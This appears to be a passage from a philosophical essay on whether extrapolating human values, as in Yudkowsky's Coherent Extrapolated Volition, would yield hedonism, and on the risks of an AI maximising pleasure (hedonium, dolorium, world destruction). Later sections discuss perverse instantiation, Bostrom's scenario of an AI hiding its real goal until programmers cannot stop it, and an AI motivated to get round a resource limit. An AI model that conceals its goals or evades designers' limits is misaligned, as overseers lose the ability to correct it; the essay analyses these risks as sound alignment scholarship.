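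If either Klein or these philosophers are right, ordinary people mind pain partly because they care about their bodies, and that creates a problem for the argument from origins. If people have this concern from birth, as Cicero's Stoic speaker believed, it passes the filter, and what remains includes something other than a desire for pleasure or an aversion to suffering. If people instead learn to care about their bodies by being hurt, a wide origin filter would remove the concern and might leave them rather like asymbolic patients, who are aware of their pains but indifferent to them.

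The evidence comes from a few people with brain damage, and philosophers still disagree about how to classify it. On the standard interpretation, these patients feel pain without its usual unpleasantness and urgency. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind reject this interpretation, but Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find their reasons relatively weak.

### One scale or two

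Pleasure and suffering seem to be opposites, but it is hard to see why if each is just a felt quality. As Heathwood points out, middle C on a piano is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo. On his theory, pleasant sensations are those people want to be having and unpleasant ones are those they want not to be having, so they are opposites in the way that desire and aversion are. He also thinks this makes them comparable, so that one person's pleasure can be as pleasant as another's headache is unpleasant if the desire and the aversion are equally strong.

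Someone who believes in hedonic tone can get a similar result by treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one dimension, as Moen does in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. *The Value of Heterogeneous Pleasures* instead defends a form of hedonism in which pleasures can feel completely unlike one another, and denies that pleasantness has a single dimension.

The disagreement affects what a person with only the residue would choose. Suppose that Anton can play a game that he will lose beautifully, with 6 units of pleasure in the play and 4 units of suffering over the defeat, or go for a walk that will give him 2 units of pleasure and no suffering. If one scale covers both, the game is worth

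6 − 4 = 2

and so is the walk, and he should not mind which he gets. If pleasure and suffering are two separate things, his desire for pleasure favours the game and his aversion to suffering favours the walk. He then needs some view about how much suffering a pleasure is worth. If he counts suffering double, for example, the game comes to

6 − (2 × 4) = −2

and he should go for the walk.

Anton would play now, because he thinks painful defeats are part of taking chess seriously. He learned this from his grandfather, and a filter that removed his love of chess would presumably remove that attitude too. Heathwood could say that Anton's choice will depend on whether the desire or the aversion is stronger, but on his theory there may be no pleasure in chess left to weigh. If pleasure and suffering are two separate felt qualities, Anton might keep both the enjoyment of the game and the misery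 of losing it, and have no way to decide whether to play.

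## Would extrapolating human values lead to pleasure alone?

If Anton filtered his own desires, the result would affect only him. The stakes would be higher if engineers built a very powerful AI to work out what people really want and then bring it about. If that AI discarded every desire that came from pleasure, it might conclude that people want only pleasure.

The best-known plan for an AI of this sort comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if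 he knew where the diamond was.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to everyone now alive. The AI would try to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky added the last condition because people change one another's minds, so the AI should not model each person as thinking alone. It would then act on the predicted wishes that people shared.

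The predictions might be unclear in several ways. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether a man will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. Strong, clear wishes count for more than weak, muddled ones, so 10 per cent of humanity with strong, clear wishes might outweigh 60 per cent with weak, muddled ones. The AI would also need more agreement to steer towards one specific future than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

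Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules on agreement before he finished the essay. He feared that if programmers fixed them in advance, people might never agree strongly enough to replace them with better ones. He still wanted to live in a world with these rules, but thought the AI need not start with them.

His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the plan only to people who are extremely confident that they can give a superintelligence complicated goals, and not for anybody's first attempt. In a note from 2023 he was more doubtful still. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, in which they bargain over the future knowing that, if the bargaining fails, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Suppose that one person in a hundred truly wants to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would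 be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. For the others, the lottery is worth

(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01

which is worse than nothing, so they would surrender the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who might miss this, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the plan. A commenter on the same page attacks the choice of voters, since people could also argue for counting the dead or for weighting votes by present influence. The plan is therefore best treated as an account of what it would mean to give people what they want, and not as a design that anyone is ready to build.

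### Would anyone ask for the filter?

The AI might well look into the history of people's desires. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind and its past would find that his real reason is that he hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

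The origin of the desire matters here because Fred himself rejects desires that come from hatred, not because the plan requires the AI to reject them. Before working out what Fred would want, the AI would check whether he wants a given desire to count. Clara knows that she came to care about Tom over many pleasant evenings, and she wants her concern for him to count, so the AI would count it.

Designers could still build in an origin filter. Yudkowsky considers a similar change, in which somebody makes the AI extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. He replies that the preference for compassion is a human judgement, so the AI can take it from the people it is modelling. The same applies to the judgement that desires which grew out of pleasure are suspect. Designers don't need to add that judgement if most people would come to hold it, and otherwise they would be imposing their own philosophy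 on everyone.

They might still want some filter. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that the usual ways of representing what people value, such as utility functions and preference orderings, are poorly suited to separating values from other signals. A ranking of Clara's preferences might show that she would rather save than spend, but not whether she values saving or regrets the habit. Filtering her desires by their origin would help little, because her love of money and her love of chemistry have the same kind of history.

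Well-informed people might choose the filter for themselves, but each person would have to make that choice as she was before filtering. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation start from people's current selves, because someone cannot begin with the standards she would adopt if she already had them. Clara's approval after filtering would count for no more than her acceptance of the second offer of the experience machine. The hedonist needs Clara to want to stop caring about Tom while she still cares about him and is much better informed. Brandt expected many learned desires to survive his own test of full information.

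Yudkowsky would probably object to this result, judging by his remarks about babies. He worries that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old from the baby's own wishes alone, it might produce a very capable infant that never became an ordinary human being, since only the parents have the idea that the baby should grow up. To him this "seems like following philosophy off a cliff". An origin filter would leave adults with roughly the desires of a newborn, so an AI that extrapolated those desires would be doing much the same thing to the adults.

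### Keeping only what everyone wants

Pleasure might also rank highest because it is the only value that people share. Suppose that Ines, Samuel and Petra all want pleasure for its own sake. Ines also wants knowledge, Samuel wants to worship God, and Petra wants there to be wilderness, whether or not anyone visits it. Each has ten points to divide among these things according to how much they value them.

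Now compare two futures. In the first, everyone has as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. The second provides 80 per cent of that pleasure and 90 per cent of the knowledge, worship and wilderness that the three of them could want. Ines gives 4 points to pleasure and 6 to knowledge, so the second future is worth

(0.8 × 4) + (0.9 × 6) = 8.6

to her, while the first is worth only 4.

| Person | What each wants for itself | Pleasure only | Mixed future |
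|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | pleasure 4, knowledge 6 | 4 | 8.6 |
| Samuel | pleasure 3, worship 7 | 3 | 8.7 |
| Petra | pleasure 3, wilderness 7 | 3 | 8.7 |

Someone who compared their lists and kept only the overlap would be left with pleasure, and would give all three the future they like less. They agree that pleasure is good, but none of them thinks it is the only good. They also agree that they would rather not have pleasure alone, though that preference isn't on any of their lists.

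I chose figures under which everyone gets nearly everything they want, but real wishes conflict. For example, Ines may want a telescope on a mountain where Samuel wants a shrine and Petra wants no people there.

The AI would then find no shared wish about the mountain. Yudkowsky says it should leave such matters to the people concerned. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so a good AI would provide the protection and let them choose their own pizza. Likewise, if the AI takes no side about the mountain, Petra still has her wish and can argue with the other two.

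A wish can prevail even if few people share it. Arbital suggests that a small group who cared strongly about animals could protect them, as long as few others had much to gain from hurting them. Petra could save a remote forest in the same way if Ines and Samuel had little use for it. But a world of pleasure alone is a very specific future, and under the rules Yudkowsky first proposed, it would need an unusual amount of agreement.

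Learning more might change some of these wishes. Samuel may stop wanting to worship if he learns there is no God, and Ines and Petra may start wanting to if they learn there is one. But the wishes for knowledge and wilderness don't depend on such a belief. Actual people also differ more than these three do. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could die out completely. Such differences are a good reason to expect few shared wishes, and so to expect the AI to do rather little, but they give it no reason to offer both people pleasure instead.

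### Many values into one

People might also reach hedonism by simplifying their values. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and begin lying whenever a lie is useful.

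Ngo compares this with how general relativity absorbed Newton's mechanics. Physicists balance a theory's simplicity against how well it fits their observations. Ngo thinks people similarly balance the simplicity of their values against keeping what they already care about, which he calls *conservatism*. But a new theory doesn't change the observations used to test it, whereas a new value may replace the old ones that someone would have used to check it, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

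A commenter on the post asks why anyone would exchange their old values for a simpler one. If a woman cares about X, Y and Z, and discovers a simple W that accounts for all three, she still cares about X, Y and Z. She might use W as a shortcut, but she would keep checking that it served them. Ngo answers that old values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, or even to settle what counts as a lie, and that a simpler value can settle such questions. Another commenter points out that people could settle conflicts one at a time, adding exceptions as they go.

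Suppose Tom shows Clara a chemistry article he has written. He is very proud of it, but it contains a mistake that nobody else will ever notice. Clara cares about both honesty and Tom's happiness, which conflict here. If she decides that only happiness ever mattered, she will praise the article.

She may have discovered something about herself, if she has thought through many such cases and found each time that she minded the lie only because of the trouble it might cause. But if she still minds it, and overrules herself because one principle is simpler than two, she has lost a value without learning anything about what she wanted. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation of the facts to another, but it is much less clear why it should be a reason to stop caring about something.

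Ngo describes how such losses could happen. Once an AI has merged most of its values into one, any value left over will look disproportionately complicated, and the AI may drop it for simplicity. If people did the same, and Petra's other values all concerned how people feel, she might stop valuing wilderness, because its value to her doesn't depend on anyone being there to enjoy it.

Simplicity also doesn't favour pleasure in particular. Ngo thinks an AI might simplify its values into pursuing power, high reward or benevolence, and even "welfare" could include friendship and knowledge. He adds that people seldom feel the urge to systematise their taste in food, and that values can also narrow, as when someone who valued friendship in general comes to care mainly about a few friends. He accepts that his account is very speculative. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand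 unifying theory for people to find.

### Refusing the pill

Yudkowsky defends having many values in a shorter essay, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than research. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them. Everything he values involves someone's experience, but the experience is only part of what he values. For example, he values a real discovery together with somebody's joy in it. He would not value beautiful pictures on a screen in a room nobody ever entered, so he would probably disagree with Petra about unvisited wilderness.

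He also explains that reducing all values to happiness requires showing that happiness is the only result that counts in any choice, not just one result of every choice or even the most important one. If he takes ibuprofen while writing, he values the relief from his headache for itself, but his main reason may be to finish what he is writing. Clara's principle about happiness would have to meet the same standard.

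In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Luke Muehlhauser argues against programming a superintelligence to maximise pleasure. He describes a machine that would give someone the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, while travelling through deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could interfere. Most people, he says, turn it down. He then cites the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately, and concludes that people desire more than pleasure and that maximising it would not be a safe shortcut to a friendly AI.

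This answers the argument that an AI should maximise pleasure because people want nothing else. Commenters doubted that it shows much more. One suggested that a better machine could stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking, and objected that the neuroscience does not show that an AI must care about travel or companionship. The objection is fair, because evidence that something other than pleasure moves people is not yet evidence that they would endorse it on reflection. An addict may strongly want a drug and wish he didn't, in which case his extrapolated volition would probably leave the drug out. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill comes closer to the evidence needed, because he has thought about the offer and stands by his answer. But he is one person, and what he would want if idealised might be different.

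### What people might learn about their desires

A hedonist can accept all this and predict that people would change their minds if they understood themselves better. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. Pearce thinks that people largely pursue one kind of state in the brain's reward system, and that the variety of things they want disguises this. If he is right, Ines seeks knowledge and Samuel worships because of how it makes them feel. Once they knew that, they might ask for the feeling directly.

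Pearce offers this only as a rule of thumb. Part of his evidence is that he has never caught himself choosing one thing when the thought of another was clearly more satisfying. But a thought can please someone without being about his own pleasure. Pearce suggests that people who sacrifice their lives for their families find the image of dying for others more satisfying than the image of living. Suppose one of them could take a pill that gave him the same satisfaction while his family died. He would surely refuse, because he wants them to be safe.

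If Pearce is right, Yudkowsky's plan could still lead to hedonism. Yudkowsky wrote that if a moral argument is so compelling that any open-minded person must accept it, the extrapolated people will accept it too. So a hedonist who thinks the argument for pleasure is that compelling doesn't need to program hedonism into the AI.

How people came to agree would matter, though. Arbital mentions that in a thousand years everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Yudkowsky gives this as a reason not to have an AI simply adopt whatever a future civilisation believes. He wants changes of mind that come from new facts, better arguments and self-knowledge. If Ines became a hedonist because somebody had altered her reward system, that would not be evidence that she had only ever valued knowledge for the feeling it gave her.

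Someone might object that present-day humans are a poor place to start. *david pearce on hedonic moral realism*, a LessWrong discussion, asks what the coherent extrapolated volition of Neanderthals would be, and our wishes may be just as limited as theirs. But the objection is awkward for hedonists, as another comment there suggests, because an AI that did not start from human psychology might see nothing valuable in bliss either.

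People's distaste for a future of pure pleasure doesn't show that their extrapolated values would reject it. Yudkowsky expects even a good future to contain things that would horrify us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. He is also wary of acting on values that people cannot yet understand. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same reasoning, a prediction that people will one day care only about pleasure might justify protecting their pleasures, but it would not justify taking away Ines's research or Petra's forest while neither of them could see why these had stopped mattering.

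## Would a target of pleasure alone be degenerate or unsafe?

Suppose a very powerful AI has the goal of producing as much pleasure minus suffering as possible, either because people turned out to want only pleasure or because its designers were hedonists and didn't ask people what they wanted. Assume also that pleasure and suffering share a scale, so that the AI can subtract one from the other. What the AI does next depends on the resources needed to produce pleasure.

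Give the AI 100 units of resources. A unit spent on human lives yields 1 unit of pleasure after subtracting suffering, and a unit spent on minds built for pleasure yields 10. If x units go to people, the total is

x + 10 × (100 − x) = 1,000 − 9x

which is highest when x is zero. People get nothing, and the total is 1,000, whereas human lives alone would have produced 100. The advantage doesn't have to be large. If a unit spent on the new minds yielded only 1.01, they would still get everything, for a total of 101.

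This future is filled with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. In *Science AMA series* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI might make it. To save resources, the AI would leave out any mental faculty not needed for pleasure, perhaps including memory, perception and language. It might simulate minds only coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of rerunning them, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

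Pleasure would then be a *degenerate target*, meaning a goal whose best outcome is one simple state repeated as often as resources allow. The term does not imply that this outcome is bad. People who think it is bad usually have one or more of three worries: that the future would be monotonous, that everyone now alive would be replaced, and that nobody could undo the outcome if it turned out to be a mistake.

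### Why everything goes to one use

Simple addition produces this result even when the AI values other goods, so the result is not specific to hedonism. Suppose the AI also values knowledge and friendship, and each unit of resources produces 10 points of pleasure, 8 of knowledge or 7 of friendship. With 100 units, producing only pleasure scores 1,000, and every mixture scores less. If a more efficient method raised the yield of knowledge to 11, the AI would switch entirely to knowledge.

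The result changes if each good has diminishing returns. Let x be the resources that go to human lives and y those that go to the new minds, and let the value of a future be ln(x) + ln(y). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as its input grows.

| To human lives | To new minds | Total pleasure | ln(x) + ln(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 991 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 90 | 910 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 550 | 7.82 |
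| 90 | 10 | 190 | 6.80 |

The best split is now 50 and 50, because moving a unit away from either use loses slightly more than it gains. The new minds being ten times as efficient doesn't change this, because writing ln(10y) instead of ln(y) adds 2.30 to every row and leaves the order unchanged.

Only logarithms give an even split. With square roots, √x + √(10y), people would get only about 9 units. Logarithms also fall without limit as their input approaches zero, so a future with no human lives would rank below any future with a few human lives, however happy the minds in the first future were. Few people would accept that on reflection. But any curve that flattens out similarly makes it less likely that everything goes to one use.

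A hedonist cannot get this protection by taking the logarithm of total pleasure. Since ln(1,000) is greater than ln(550), the new minds would still get everything. Diminishing returns spread resources only if they apply separately to at least two things, so the hedonist would have to care about how pleasure is distributed among people or kinds of pleasure, as well as the total.

### Would it be monotonous?

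Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) argues that nearly all standard theories of how to compare populations lead to a monotonous future. In a world called Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives, and no two are much alike. In another world, Homogeneity, the same number of individuals exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety.

If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare level of the best-off, that world would be better, since nearly everyone would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same number of individuals as Homogeneity, at the same level of welfare, so anyone who thinks that only welfare levels matter must call the two equally good. It follows that Homogeneity is better than Variety.

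This proof doesn't depend on pleasure. If welfare consisted of friendship or achievement, the copies would still be the best outcome, though they might be more appealing. A commenter on MacAskill's blog notes that if friendship is part of welfare, and requires friends who differ from oneself, the unit to copy would have to be a whole community. Many copies of an improved Earth sound much less bleak than many copies of one blissful moment.

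The philosopher William MacAskill is developing the Saturation View with Christian Tarsney. On this view, similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate, up to a ceiling. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience, a world that repeats one kind can never reach a value of 6, while a world with all nine can approach 9. These experiences could all be pleasures, so someone who thinks only pleasure is good for people could accept a version of this view.

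Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some individuals worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View* that variety makes the world better without benefiting anyone in particular. He also asks readers whether they would spend a very long life repeating their best moment. Many would refuse, even if guaranteed not to get bored, and he thinks the same preference for variety should apply across lives. He accepts that the view will do little to persuade people who don't share this intuition.

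Variety might also reduce total pleasure very little. In *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, Dickens (2025) argues for filling most of the universe with "Welfareans", beings much happier than humans. A commenter objected that a billion copies of a wonderful experience are not a billion times better than one. Dickens replied that the beings could all be different, with the worst experience only a bit worse than the best. If the best kind of mind produced 10 units of pleasure and the next-best kinds produced 9.9, a varied future would contain about 1 per cent less pleasure. A strict maximiser would still make the copies, but the hedonist who built it would have little reason to insist on them.

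The hedonist may also deny that this is a problem, arguing that monotony is bad for people because it bores them, and these minds are never bored. Anyone who calls their world impoverished is assuming that something besides pleasure matters, which is the point in dispute. The LessWrong entry on hedonium records both attitudes. Some people think a universe full of it would be good, while others find it undesirable and take that as evidence that values do not reduce to happiness.

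This is a fair reply to the worry about monotony. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe both sides of the disagreement. A future of "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported far more happiness. Finding hedonium bleak does not settle which view is right.

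### Would it replace people?

In the first calculation, the AI gave people nothing because it had a better use for what they were made of and lived on. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes a version of this problem that Dale Jamieson described in 1984. A utilitarian who adds up welfare seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone, as long as equally happy people replace them. Knutsson adds a case in which the world is already a paradise without suffering. If someone could kill everyone in it and create beings with slightly more total well-being, traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

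A hedonist can reply that even if only pleasure is good for a person, it does not follow that anyone may kill one person to make room for a happier one. On this view, death is bad for Clara because it deprives her of the pleasures she would have had. To conclude that the new minds make up for her death, we must add her loss to their gains and assume that we should always aim for the larger total. Dickens rejects the second step because he thinks someone can want as much welfare as possible while still obeying moral rules. He expects the correct ethics to include a rule against taking other people's things.

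But an AI that only maximises the total has no such rule. Its designers would have to add one, and by adding it they would admit that they cared about more than the total.

In a passage Knutsson translates, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö hopes that humanity will one day give way to wiser and happier successors, and imagines a sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have in mind a gradual change in which nobody is killed. People already leave the world to their descendants, so a slow succession need not wrong anyone. But a maximiser would have a reason to hurry, because each unit it spent on people while it waited would produce only a tenth as much pleasure as one spent on their successors.

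### What if the AI is wrong about pleasure?

Suppose an instrument measures how much pleasure a state of mind contains. It gives a reading of 10 for state A, which is worth 9, and 12 for state B, which is worth nothing because the instrument tracks wanting instead of liking. With one unit of resources per mind, the AI has two options.

| | Reading | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minds in state A | 1,000 | 900 |
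| 100 minds in state B | 1,200 | 0 |

The AI chooses B, which results in a universe of craving that nobody enjoys. A hedonist should be as appalled by it as anyone. The reply that critics of hedonism beg the question doesn't help here, because the AI has lost everything of value by the hedonist's own standard.

The instrument may be accurate overall. It was only slightly wrong about A, and it might be right about a million other states. But a maximiser searches for the state with the highest reading, and the states that the instrument overrates most are among the most likely to have that reading.

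Making the AI doubt its instrument does not remove the danger. Suppose it knows that A is worth 9, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is worth 12 and a 20 per cent chance that B is worth nothing. It expects B to yield

0.8 × 1,200 = 960

against 900 for A, so it still puts everything into B and accepts one chance in five of ending up with nothing. An even division would guarantee at least 450 and yield 930 on average. A linear maximiser turns this down for the sake of 30 units.

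Bostrom's shortcuts carry the same risk, since the AI would keep whichever ones passed "according to its definition of pleasure". If pleasure consists partly in wanting the experience one is having, as Heathwood thinks, then an AI that removed everything but a crude reward circuit might remove the pleasure too. The error would also be harder to discover, because minds without memory or language could not complain that their lives had become joyless, as humans would.

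A related problem is *perverse instantiation*, Bostrom's name for cases in which an AI achieves its programmed goal in a way its programmers never intended. An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through his examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile might freeze their facial muscles into a grin. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy, it might put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on.

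The frozen faces are a failure by any standard, since smiling is not pleasure. But if the electrodes cause pleasure, the AI has done what a hedonist should want, and programmers horrified by this have learned that they were not hedonists. The essay quotes Bostrom as saying that the AI may understand perfectly well what the programmers meant, and use that understanding to hide its real goal until they can no longer stop it. The essay notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think this assumes a particular style of AI that nobody has to build.

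How bad a mistake would be depends on how far a future can depart from the best one and still be good enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. They argue that, on most plausible moral views, few of the futures we might reach without deliberately aiming for the best would qualify. If value adds up, as it does for the hedonist's AI, a mostly great future needs almost all the available resources in almost exactly the right arrangement, because the best arrangements are probably far better than nearly all the others. On this view, a future with a hundred billion free and happy people around one star would have almost none of the value of the best feasible future.

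So the hedonist has more to lose from a small error than someone with less demanding standards. He may also get only one attempt. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect essentially all the resources that will ever be available to be claimed during the first period of space settlement, and think this could happen within decades, or even years, if AI greatly speeds up industry.

The outcome could even be worse than nothing. Shulman's counterpart to hedonium is *dolorium*, hardware designed to produce as much pain as possible. He argued that pleasure and pain should take about the same energy to produce, and Knutsson replied that hardware for pain might still be cheaper or easier to build. So if an instrument misread intense suffering as intense pleasure, the resources required would not stop the AI from making dolorium instead of hedonium.

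### If only suffering counts

If the AI tried only to remove suffering, on the view that suffering matters much more than pleasure, it would score a world with 1,000 units of pleasure and 1 of suffering at −1 and an empty world at 0. By that measure, the AI should empty the world even to prevent a single headache.

Karl Popper proposed replacing the greatest happiness for the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. Popper's principle therefore gives the ruler a duty to use it, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

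Popper also had principles against tyranny and in favour of tolerating the tolerant, and the ruler might seem to violate both. Smart replied that people oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the weapon went off. If the two principles conflicted with the duty to reduce suffering, he thought anyone who took that duty seriously would have to override them.

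In *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, Tabatabaei (2026) treats the argument as one of the most important challenges to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts.

Knutsson does not deny that negative utilitarianism can recommend killing everyone. He replies that people who reject it for this reason usually prefer traditional utilitarianism, which can recommend the same thing. Suppose people now have 100 units of pleasure and 20 of suffering, and an AI could replace them with beings who have 1,000 and 300. Pleasure minus suffering would rise from 80 to 700, so the traditional utilitarian approves. If these are the only options, the negative utilitarian objects, because suffering would rise from 20 to 300.

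Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent something bad is less objectionable than killing to create more pleasure. He mentions police officers who shoot someone about to attack the public and vets who put down injured animals. These cases seem easier to accept, but the attacker is a threat, and the animal benefits from its death. Most of the people Smart's ruler would kill threaten nobody and would much rather go on living.

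In practice, eliminating all sentient life might be a poor way to reduce suffering. Creatures that suffer could evolve again, and an AI powerful enough to kill everyone might spread through space and create many more sentient beings. Knutsson therefore thinks it unlikely that a negative utilitarian should ever use an AI to do this. But these are only doubts about the method, so an AI that was confident it could avoid these problems would have no reason left to hold back.

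Knutsson's comparison shows that a hedonist cannot use Smart's example as evidence that pleasure minus suffering is the safer target, but it doesn't show that either target is safe.

### Safeguards

The most obvious precaution is to keep pleasure as one value among several. This works only if the values have diminishing returns or something similar, since maximizing a simple sum would again send all resources to whichever good needs the least to produce. If an AI instead divided 100 units of resources to maximize ln(x) + ln(y), with x going to human lives and y to pleasure, human lives would keep 50 units even if the AI's idea of pleasure was completely wrong and the other 50 produced nothing of value.

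But adding values does not make a good future easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. If a future scores 1 for happiness and 0.01 for autonomy, the product is 0.01. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but their product averages about 0.03. A designer who left out one important factor might lose most of what she wanted to protect.

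Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole approach. It argues that people discover what is worth caring about only by living their own lives, and criticises MacAskill for treating experience as a map that someone can measure and score. That is a good reason not to give an AI a finished list of values. But a powerful AI will affect people's lives whatever its designers do, so they still have to decide what it should leave alone.

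A designer might instead tell the AI to be unsure which theory is right. Say it gives hedonism a 20 per cent chance, and otherwise thinks that a future of blissful machines is worth nothing. Human lives are worth 100 on either theory, while the machines are worth 1,000 if hedonism is true. On average, the machines are worth

0.2 × 1,000 = 200

so they win, although the AI thinks hedonism is probably false. Any chance above one in ten would be enough.

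The designer could prevent this by measuring each theory's values on a scale from 0 for an empty world to 1 for the best outcome. The machines would then score 0.2. Human lives would score 0.1 if hedonism is true and 1 if it is not, or

(0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.82

on average. The facts and probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the choice of scale decides what happens to everyone.

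Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second kind of scale implausible because it depends on how large the reachable universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, the discovery should have made people give less than a billionth as much weight to theories on which value has no upper limit. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer, such theories get more influence, not less, at least when all the options are better than extinction. They call the problem thorny and draw no firm conclusions. Still, it is risky to rely on moral uncertainty to restrain a hedonist AI, because the same uncertainty could push an undecided AI towards hedonium.

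Designers could also ask the AI for a fixed amount of pleasure, such as 1,000 units, instead of as much as possible. Bostrom answers that the AI could never be certain it had produced enough, so it would keep building and checking. If the designers told it to stop at 95 per cent confidence, it might still reach that point in a way people would dislike. These possibilities depend on the AI pursuing its goal far more stubbornly than a person would, and the IEET essay expresses uncertainty about how seriously to take them.

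A simpler limit would be to try things on a small scale. If the AI could spend only 10 of its 100 units of resources on state B before people independently checked the results, they would discover that B was worthless. The mistake would lose 90 units of real pleasure, and the remaining resources could still produce 810 in state A. But the AI's instrument reads 12 per unit of resources for B and 10 for A, so the AI would think the limit had reduced total pleasure by 180 units. It would therefore have a reason to get round the limit, and the designers would need a way to enforce it that did not depend on the AI's agreement.

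MacAskill recommends something similar for society. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a forum post about his 2025 essays, he wants people to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, instead of committing now to one picture of that future. Aiming for viatopia addresses the risk of irreversible mistakes without requiring anyone to settle whether hedonism is true.

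Requiring consent would protect people from replacement more directly. If the AI had to leave people and their resources alone unless they agreed, and they kept 10 units, total pleasure would fall from 1,000 to 910, which seems a small loss. A reply to *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a forum post that argues for converting the universe, proposes a similar arrangement. Its writer doesn't object to hedonists converting their own share of the universe and would trade with them, but refuses to give them 99.9999 per cent of the universe.

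Dickens fears that the shares would be reversed. He guesses that only a tiny minority would spend their resources on much happier beings, and that the future would be less than 1 per cent as good as it could have been. The beings who would benefit don't exist yet, so they cannot ask for a share. Bargaining might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that it is vulnerable to extortion, since someone who knows what others value can threaten to destroy those things.

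Consent would also mean little if the AI could first change what people wanted. Clara would accept the experience machine after losing her concern for Tom, and an AI that needed her consent might cause her to lose it. The rule would have to count only answers people give before the AI alters their desires. Even then, everyone might trust the same faulty instrument and choose state B. They would be safer if they did not all have to decide at once. Ines could go first while Petra waited, as long as Ines could still come back and tell her what it was like.
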